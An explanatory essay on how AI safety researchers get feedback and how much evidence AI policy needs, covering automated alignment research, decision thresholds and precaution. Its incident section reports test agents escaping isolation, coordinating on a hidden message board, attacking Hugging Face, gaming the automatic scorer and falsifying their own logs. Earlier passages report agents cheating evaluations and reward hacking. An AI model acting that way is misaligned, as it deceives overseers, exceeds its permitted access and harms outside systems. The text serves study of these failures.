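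A lack of adoption is stronger evidence about whether a tool reduces risk than adoption is. Suppose 95% of the tools that reduce risk gain users, and so do 60% of the tools that don't. If a tool has a 50% chance of reducing risk before we know whether it has users, learning that it has some raises the probability to 61%, and learning that it has none lowers it to 11%.

### Failures that researchers can repair in the laboratory

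Researchers get faster feedback on failures they can trigger whenever they like. They can retrain a model, repeat the tests and see within hours whether it still misbehaves.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, got a score from a separate evaluator and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could read one another's results.

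The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model told the truth in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. That mean is zero if any result is zero, so the agents had to improve the model on every test. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

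For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the misbehaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

The methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The proxies also sometimes gave conflicting results. When Chen and colleagues made the agents look for more novel methods, scores on the main tests were as good or better, but in the simulated conversations the novel method did worse on sycophancy and much better on power seeking.

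Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents learned from each result, so the comparison may reflect the value of feedback more than the quality of the ideas. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, so the optimizer's curse probably inflated it.

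Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. They excluded all 39 attempts, but undetected cheating may remain in the results.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had used the audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

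Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research without good tests. Some failures have no test because nobody has seen them yet. Others may appear only when an AI agent works for days, so one experiment would take as long as a hundred of those in the paper. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to get feedback on.

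*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such tasks could go wrong. Developers might know that they had failed to find a way to make the next system safe. Or they might wrongly believe they had succeeded, because the research looked compelling but contained errors that neither people nor AI systems noticed. Where people can't judge the work well, a convincing result may be almost as likely when a method fails as when it works, which would make it a poor proxy for success.

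### The Hugging Face incident

Laboratory tests cover only the failures someone thought to test for, but real incidents can reveal others. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. AI agents that should have been working separately and without internet access escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

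Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

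OpenAI published its own findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that had more time to reason were also more likely to find the board.

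OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour during training. In one exercise, a model had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The model obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, even though the reward was meant to be a proxy for doing the task properly. Similar attempts became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage.

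Even with so much data, the cause of the attack is not entirely clear. OpenAI says a primary cause was that the agents were searching for answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to deceive the scorer.

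The agents also tried falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All were small in scale, and in their written reasoning about the falsification, the agents discussed the automatic scorer, not human readers. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Still, people learn from an incident only if its records are accurate, and more capable agents might falsify them better.

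OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of them late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs that happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first message. So the feedback existed, but the people who could have acted on it either didn't receive it or didn't understand how serious it was.

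After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and strengthened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

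Some of these changes have supporting evidence. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems, and found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have triggered an alert more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this may overstate how well it would catch something new.

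The independent investigators could not check the changes, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. They had six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and let the company remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations that also assess whether a developer's planned fixes reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

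### Whether the lessons will carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in an essay for MIRI that people must make AI safe on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems. But some problems may not appear in weaker systems, and others may return after people seem to have fixed them. Nobody can safely observe what an AI system does when it has a real chance to take over, just as an employer who never leaves a new cashier alone with the till can't observe whether the cashier would steal.

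Yudkowsky considers the reply that researchers could produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. He says this would help to the extent that they foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in the real case. Suppose there are ten such problems, each fatal if unsolved, and researchers have a 90% chance of solving each one. If the chances are independent, they have a 35% chance of solving all ten. But if laboratory work had raised the chance for each problem from 80% to 90%, it would have more than tripled the overall chance, from 11% to 35%. Laboratory work can therefore be very valuable even if Yudkowsky is right that it probably won't be enough.

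Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, concludes that researchers should generally concentrate on problems they can't solve by trial and error. If people can see what goes wrong with AI and fix it, they will probably survive, so most of the danger lies in futures where they can't.

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible futures, trial and error works in 70, and 2 of these end in catastrophe. It fails in the other 30, and 15 of these end in catastrophe. Work that only improved trial and error where it already functions could prevent at most 2 of the 17 catastrophes. It could still be the better choice, because it may be much easier to do well. Preventing half of the 2 would do more good than preventing 5% of the 15. Researchers may also find ways to test what nobody could test before, which would move some futures from the dangerous group to the safer one.

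*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI system that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it accepts correction fully. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are more hopeful that developers can learn as they go. Their approach for Google DeepMind relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI capabilities will not jump far ahead after a modest increase in computing power and research effort. If capabilities do grow this gradually, developers can test their methods on each new system, see which assumptions no longer hold, and prepare for the next few steps without having to solve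 the problem for every possible system at once.

However, continuity does not guarantee enough time. Shah and colleagues allow that AI systems may speed up AI research, so that small steps follow one another quickly. OpenAI took almost ten weeks from the first unauthorised message to understand what its agents had done. If a new generation of models had arrived every month, OpenAI would have been two generations behind.

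The incident somewhat supports the gradual view. Agents tried to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer at a stage when they could not take over anything much larger than a few computer systems. They usually wrote down what they were doing and why, and the developer changed its practices afterwards. Chen and colleagues' finding that repairs carried over to larger models also supports this view, though those models were far less capable than the best systems of 2026.

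Other observations fit Yudkowsky's warning that problems return. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has seen, yet its models have found more complex ones. In April 2026, before the incident, Redwood Research's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argued that known techniques had not overcome the misbehaviour of current models. It attributed this mainly to the rewards models get in training for tasks that are hard to check.

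In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the independent investigators, writes that a typical publicly known case six months earlier involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She was struck by how far the incident went beyond this, and feels that it is more than halfway from there to an AI takeover. This is a personal impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring such a distance. She adds that the next warning may be less clear, because agents that set out to fool human investigators could hide their tracks better, and companies could play down what happened.

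Both sides could have expected an incident like this one, so it is weak evidence for either view. It would be more informative to test whether people can predict the failures of the next generation of models from what they know about the current one. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI system to make these predictions, using earlier generations as practice. If the predictions kept missing serious failures, it would seem much less likely that developers can reproduce every dangerous problem in advance. Developers would have some reason to trust their methods for one more generation if the predictions included nearly all the serious failures, but they would still have no direct evidence about a system that could kill everyone.

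### Comparing the proxies

The table compares the proxies by how soon a result arrives, how easily people can attribute it to the work, and how closely it relates to preventing a catastrophe. It lists repairs tested on a more capable model separately, because they give some direct evidence about whether lessons carry over.

| Proxy | Speed | Attribution | Relevance to the final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
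| Citations, users and funding | Weeks to years | Easy for the adoption itself, but adoption does not reveal any effect on risk | Low, except that a tool nobody uses can't help |
| Failures repaired in the laboratory | Hours for simple failures, days or more for those that appear only in long tasks | Good, because researchers can compare the same model with and without the repair | Moderate if later systems fail in similar ways, low if they don't |
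| Repairs tested on a more capable model | Hours if the model already exists, otherwise months | Good if researchers keep an unrepaired version for comparison | Higher, but only for systems that are still safe to test |
| Real incidents | Unpredictable, and people may take weeks to notice | Poor, because several causes act at once | High for present systems, including failures nobody thought to test, but uncertain for much more capable ones |

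## How much evidence to require before acting on AI risk

A family can sensibly buy a smoke alarm without evidence that its house will catch fire. It needs only a rough idea of how likely a fire is, how much it could lose, and how much the alarm would help. A government can think about AI the same way while researchers still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose AI could cause a disaster costing £1,000 billion. A government is considering a rule that would make developers guard their models more closely. The rule would cost £5 billion and remove a fifth of the risk. Let p be the probability of the disaster without the rule, s the share of that risk the rule removes, L the loss and C the cost. On average, the rule is worth having if

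p × s × L > C

so p must be above C/(s × L), which is 5/(0.2 × 1,000), or 2.5%.

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same threshold. If no disaster is coming, introducing the rule wastes £5 billion. If one is coming, going without the rule saves £5 billion but gives up a one-in-five chance of preventing it, which is worth £200 billion, so the net loss is £195 billion. The second mistake is 39 times as costly as the first, so the rule is worth having if the odds of a disaster are better than 1 to 39. A government can therefore introduce the rule even if it believes a disaster probably won't happen.

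Other policies have very different thresholds, as these made-up figures show.

| Policy | Cost (£ billion) | Share of the risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers report incidents and test results | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Make developers guard their models more closely | 5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Halt the development of more capable models | 200 | 80% | 25% |

Someone who starts with a probability of 1% already has reason to support the reporting rule. They would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to support the security rule, and 33 to support the halt. The amount of evidence needed depends on the policy, just as chemotherapy takes more evidence to justify than aspirin.

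### What waiting costs

The government could also wait for better evidence. If the probability of the disaster is 10%, introducing the security rule now is worth 0.1 × 200 − 5, or £15 billion on average. Now suppose that in three years researchers will find out whether the disaster is coming. The government would then pay for the rule only if it was needed. But by then developers may have spread poorly guarded models around the world, so that the rule would remove only a tenth of the risk. In that case, waiting is worth 0.1 × (100 − 5), or £9.5 billion on average, and acting now is better.

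If the rule would still remove 18% of the risk in three years, waiting is worth £17.5 billion and the government should wait. If that share falls to 15.5%, waiting and acting now are equally good.

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision is expected to improve that decision. If researchers could tell the government today whether a disaster is coming, the government would save £5 billion in the nine cases out of ten where none is, or £4.5 billion on average. It should not give up more than that to find out, and £4.5 billion is the expected cost of letting the share fall from 20% to 15.5%.

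The option of waiting also raises the threshold for acting now. If the share would fall to 10%, acting now beats waiting only when the probability of disaster is above about 4.8%. If the share would fall only to 18%, the probability has to be above 20%. So someone who puts the probability at 3% can agree that the rule is better than nothing and still sensibly prefer to wait.

But researchers rarely provide certainty. Suppose their study will instead have an 80% chance of detecting a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the government waits for the study and acts only on a positive result, waiting is worth about £13.6 billion even if the share falls only to 18%, so acting now is better. If the evidence never comes, waiting for it has the same effect as rejecting the rule.

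Governments can also repeal rules. Suppose the government pays £1 billion of the cost during the three years and the other £4 billion only if the danger turns out to be real. Acting now is then worth £18.6 billion, more than waiting in any of these examples. This value holds only if the government would repeal the rule, and companies that benefit from a rule may fight to keep it.

How much evidence to require before acting depends partly on which mistakes can be undone. Nobody can undo an extinction, and a developer can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, after publishing them. A developer who delays publication by three months can still publish later, so a short delay can be worth it even when the danger is unlikely.

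### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, which supporters of face masks relied on in 2020, has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak form. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This fits the threshold model well because it does not accept uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but still requires a measure to be worth its cost.

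Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that might be dangerous. On the strictest reading, nobody may do it until they have shown that it is safe.

The usual objection to the strong precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed at length, is that precautions carry risks too, so the principle, taken literally, forbids every option. For example, a village that keeps its children away from the river to stop them drowning will end up with adults who can't swim. If the village must prove an option safe before choosing it, it can neither let children near the river nor keep them away, because it can't prove that either is safe.

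Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a historical example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government tried to restrict encryption software because it would help criminals hide their messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

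Narayanan and Kapoor see similar dangers in "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people or companies can obtain powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that if many products relied on the same few models, an attacker who found a weakness in one model could exploit it in every product built on that model, as people who wrote computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer independent researchers would also have the access they need to study how to make the models safe.

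The threshold model can include such risks. If the security rule had a 1% chance of causing an equally large disaster, its expected cost would rise from £5 billion to £15 billion, and the threshold from 2.5% to 7.5%. This weakens the case for the rule, but it doesn't show that doing nothing is the safe choice.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

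The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the dilemma slightly differently, warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be impossible to reduce the risk at all. In the threshold model, an ineffective measure has a low s, an unnecessary one has a low p, and waiting until after a leap could reduce s to zero. Entrenchment, the later edition's concern, means that governments won't repeal a measure that fails.

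The dilemma became a public argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. A few days before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, and that major legislation without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good.

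They still favored action. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and wanted more transparency from developers and a system to give early warning of danger. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. For example, a chatbot that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds very little risk.

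Their standard makes sense for a policy like the halt in the table, which is expensive and hard to reverse, but less so for a cheap reporting rule. They did not define "highly committal", so opponents of any rule could claim the high standard applies to it.

Bommasani later worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. Its definition of evidence covers observed harm as well as predictions, simulations, comparisons with historical cases, and tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. By that definition, a policymaker can have evidence about a disaster that has never happened.

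### Probabilities that people can reject

The threshold model requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a usable one for human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a well-tested model of how something works. Insurers have records of millions of car accidents. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a well-tested model, so their probabilities are personal judgements.

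These judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Under the thresholds in the table, a government that used the experts' median would introduce the reporting rule and the security rule, while one that used the superforecasters' median would introduce only the reporting rule.

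A track record doesn't show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Telling which is better with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts using one common scoring method, and about a trillion using another. A forecaster who reports every one-in-a-million risk as 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

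The size of the loss is also a problem, because extinction would be far worse than losing £1,000 billion. If the loss were a thousand times as large, the threshold for halting AI development would fall from 25% to 0.025%, and even the superforecasters' median estimate would justify a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness justifies believing in God. People who use such large numbers should at least shrink the rough estimates they combine with them.

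The probabilities are unreliable, but a government still has to decide on the security rule, even if it doesn't estimate them. If it rejects the rule, it acts as though the expected benefit is less than £5 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want to restrict AI development must justify their probability estimates, while those who oppose restrictions need not. Their reason is that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is an argument about what governments may legitimately do, and it has some force even if the risk is high. But it has little bearing on policies that hardly restrict anyone, such as funding research.

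Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

Another reader pointed out that a forecast of disaster may already allow for what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers were sure of deflecting any dangerous asteroid, they would forecast almost no chance of an impact, even though someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. The threshold model needs the probability of disaster without the policy. This is hard to estimate for AI because customers want products that follow instructions, so companies try to make their systems controllable anyway.

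### Preparing for harm from any source

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as an alternative to restrictions. For example, governments could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Measures that also reduce risks not involving AI can be worthwhile even for people who think the risk from AI is small. Suppose the chance of a disastrous biological attack is 2% without AI, and AI adds another 1%. If a measure is worth taking only when the risk it addresses is above 2.5%, one that worked only against attacks using AI would fall short, but one that worked equally well against all attacks would qualify because the total risk is 3%.

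But screening DNA orders would not stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging developers to release open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Bengio and colleagues also found limited evidence that resilience measures work. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently ask for less evidence here because these measures restrict freedom less, but they are still asking governments to act on incomplete evidence.

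They set a higher bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than actual harm, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal democratic processes. An emergency order banning a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do all three.

### Who produces the evidence

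Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence policymakers wait for won't give them the fair picture they usually expect, because AI companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what they can easily measure.

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that occasionally threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but it would not have helped Microsoft's reputation.

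A lack of reported danger is less reassuring when developers can choose what to disclose. Suppose the probability that a new kind of model is dangerous starts at 5%. If developers had to report what they found, there might be a 60% chance that the public would have heard about a real danger by now. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability to about 2.1%, which is below the 2.5% threshold for the security rule. If developers can withhold bad results, the chance of hearing might be only 10%. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability only to about 4.5%, and the rule would still be worth having.

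Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can check whether a language model insults a group of people, and developers can train it not to. Biases in the words the model associates with that group are subtler and harder to detect. A policymaker who acts only on measured harm may deal with the insults and miss the associations. The risk of a harm that has never happened is even harder to measure, and it can be high despite a clean record, as it was for the space shuttle before the Challenger disaster.

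However, such biases can also exaggerate the danger. People who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety research, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this inflates estimates of the risk. A policymaker who learns that the evidence is biased should be less sure of the answer, but not necessarily more worried.

Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, since the rule would improve that understanding.

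In the waiting example, waiting was worth £9.5 billion if the answer came when the security rule could remove only 10% of the risk, and £17.5 billion if it came when the rule could still remove 18%. A reporting rule that cost £0.1 billion and brought the answer forward by that much would add £8 billion to the value of waiting.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

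They also think companies should be legally required to write dangers down. They quote legal advice that warns companies against doing so, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. An engineer who follows this advice might tell her manager about a fault but never put it in an email. If the law required written risk assessments, and courts could compare them across companies, each company would have a reason to look for faults and record them.

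One objection is that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to complete some of the most demanding items. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

A better objection is that information helps only if somebody uses it. OpenAI's staff saw some of their agents' unauthorised messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but did not realise how serious the messages were. A regulator with only three people to read a thousand risk assessments could easily miss an important one.

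The two camps agree on more than you would expect from the titles of their papers. Bommasani and colleagues asked for transparency and incident reporting in 2024, and Narayanan and Kapoor support "evidence-seeking policies", a term both camps use. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

Bommasani and colleagues disagree more clearly with Casper and colleagues about how much to study a reporting rule before passing it. Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that no solid evidence supported the chosen thresholds and called for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor guide to danger, but they argue that if a registration rule's threshold is badly chosen, the worst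 result is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues have the better argument if the rule only requires companies to register. Their argument would be weaker if registration became a licence that officials could refuse.

### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more research. They present three similar-sounding quotations and ask readers to guess which one comes from the debate over AI. The other two come from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and a 1990 paper against climate action.

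The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company facing regulation will probably ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous. If 95% of companies with dangerous products do this, and 90% of companies with harmless products do too, the request has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence that the product is dangerous.

The evidence about smoking was also stronger. By 1965 researchers had compared the death rates of large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies were casting doubt on existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so someone who says the evidence is thin may be right.

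Either side of the debate can find precedents. People waited too long to act on tobacco, but a government that restricted encryption out of fear later had to relax the restrictions. Neither side has counted how often early warnings about new technologies turned out to be right.

The tobacco comparison does support the narrower conclusion that AI companies should have to disclose their results, whatever one thinks of the risk. Tobacco companies knew more about their products than they told the public, and AI companies also hold results that outsiders can't see. Several people who signed the 2024 call for evidence-based policy have since cited tobacco as a failure to avoid.

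Casper and colleagues also charge that the paper did not disclose that five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had ties to companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 a note appeared on the paper's website that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not identify those affiliations.

Readers should have had this information. It matters most for the paper's central claim, because how much evidence counts as "high" enough is a judgement, and someone with shares in an AI company might require more evidence without noticing. But the other 12 authors signed the same text, and a financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Some of the paper's recommendations, such as reporting on incidents and on how developers test their models, would also cost AI companies money. When many of the same people wrote on the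 subject again in 2025, they listed their ties to companies.

### Agreeing in advance what would count

People who disagree about the risk may still agree on what to do if particular evidence appears. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a certain ability, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted in 2024 that the blueprint closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that some AI companies had already promised to make. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer would have to guard it well enough that terrorists could not steal it.

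Sceptics can accept such a commitment because it requires little if the dangerous ability never appears, and people who expect the ability soon can accept it because the safeguards will be ready. Agreeing in advance also makes it harder to demand more evidence each time some arrives. But the trigger has to come early enough. Transformer warned that if politicians waited for a model to reach the trigger and then took two years to pass a law, they might be too late. It therefore called for governments to make companies adopt commitments and keep to them, but considered it premature to write particular triggers into law.

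A commitment must also specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares two views. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger, and wants researchers to design tests that would convince the public, such as a randomised trial of whether novices can make biological weapons with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

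Whether to act on an inconclusive result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues' trial of novices in a biology laboratory, which used harmless stand-ins for weapons work, left open whether AI models slightly hindered novices or roughly doubled their success. Regulators could not act on this result if they had to prove danger, while developers who had to prove safety could not release the models without safeguards.

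### When developers cannot rule danger out

Some developers have partly reversed the burden of proof for themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated it as having "High" capability in biology and added safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

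In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same approach to cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra, a model it had not yet released, did well enough in early tests that the company said "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time". A model at this level could find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human help. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) stressed that OpenAI's statement was a warning and not a final verdict.

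OpenAI moved its work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had put the stricter controls in place as a precaution more than three weeks earlier, before it was sure they were needed.

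Reversing the burden of proof also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. If a regulator has to prove danger, a developer that runs only ten attempts is unlikely to find anything that would restrict it. But ten attempts are too few to lift any restrictions if the developer has to rule danger out. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 attempts without a success to rule out a success rate above 1%.

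A rule to add safeguards unless tests rule out danger becomes a problem when no test could do so, perhaps because models can detect when they are being tested. The rule then requires safeguards on every model, whatever the tests find. Suppose safeguards cost £5 million per model and prevent £200 million of harm for each dangerous model. Protecting a hundred models costs £500 million, which prevents £2 billion of harm if ten of them are dangerous but only £200 million if one is.

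"We cannot rule it out" is not enough by itself to justify a burdensome safeguard. A handful of tests cannot rule out either a one-in-a-million chance or a one-in-five chance of harm, but the two call for very different responses. Developers should also say roughly how likely they think the danger is and what result would persuade them to lift the safeguards. Otherwise, a temporary precaution may become permanent, and a warning that applies to every model will not help anyone decide which ones to worry about.

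Keeping a model from the public has drawbacks that isolating it in a laboratory doesn't. People who defend computer systems could use a model like Astra to find weaknesses before attackers do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was working to make Astra generally available because it didn't think keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was a good strategy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor say that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting a model gains little time. Those months could still be useful if defenders spend them repairing their systems.

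The precaution turned out to be justified for Astra, but one case doesn't show how often such alarms are false. To find out, developers would have to keep testing the models they had restricted and publish how many turned out to be harmless.

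## When the direction of the effect is unknown

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an intervention does good or harm overall. It is a harder problem than doubting that the intervention works, because an unnecessary safeguard wastes money, but one that makes a disaster more likely does far more damage.

Suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise does nothing. It does 20 units of good on average, and a donor who thinks the stakes are ten times as high should value it ten times as much. If the project also has a 1.9% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, it does 1 unit of good on average, but if that chance is 2.1%, it does 1 unit of harm. Raising the stakes tenfold makes both results ten times as large, which doesn't help the donor choose. People who work on extinction risk often answer doubts about their chance of success by pointing to how much is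 at stake, but that answer fails when their work might make things worse.

Feedback normally reveals harm. Doctors widely prescribed anti-arrhythmic drugs until a trial showed that some of them increased deaths, and without the trial they would probably have continued.

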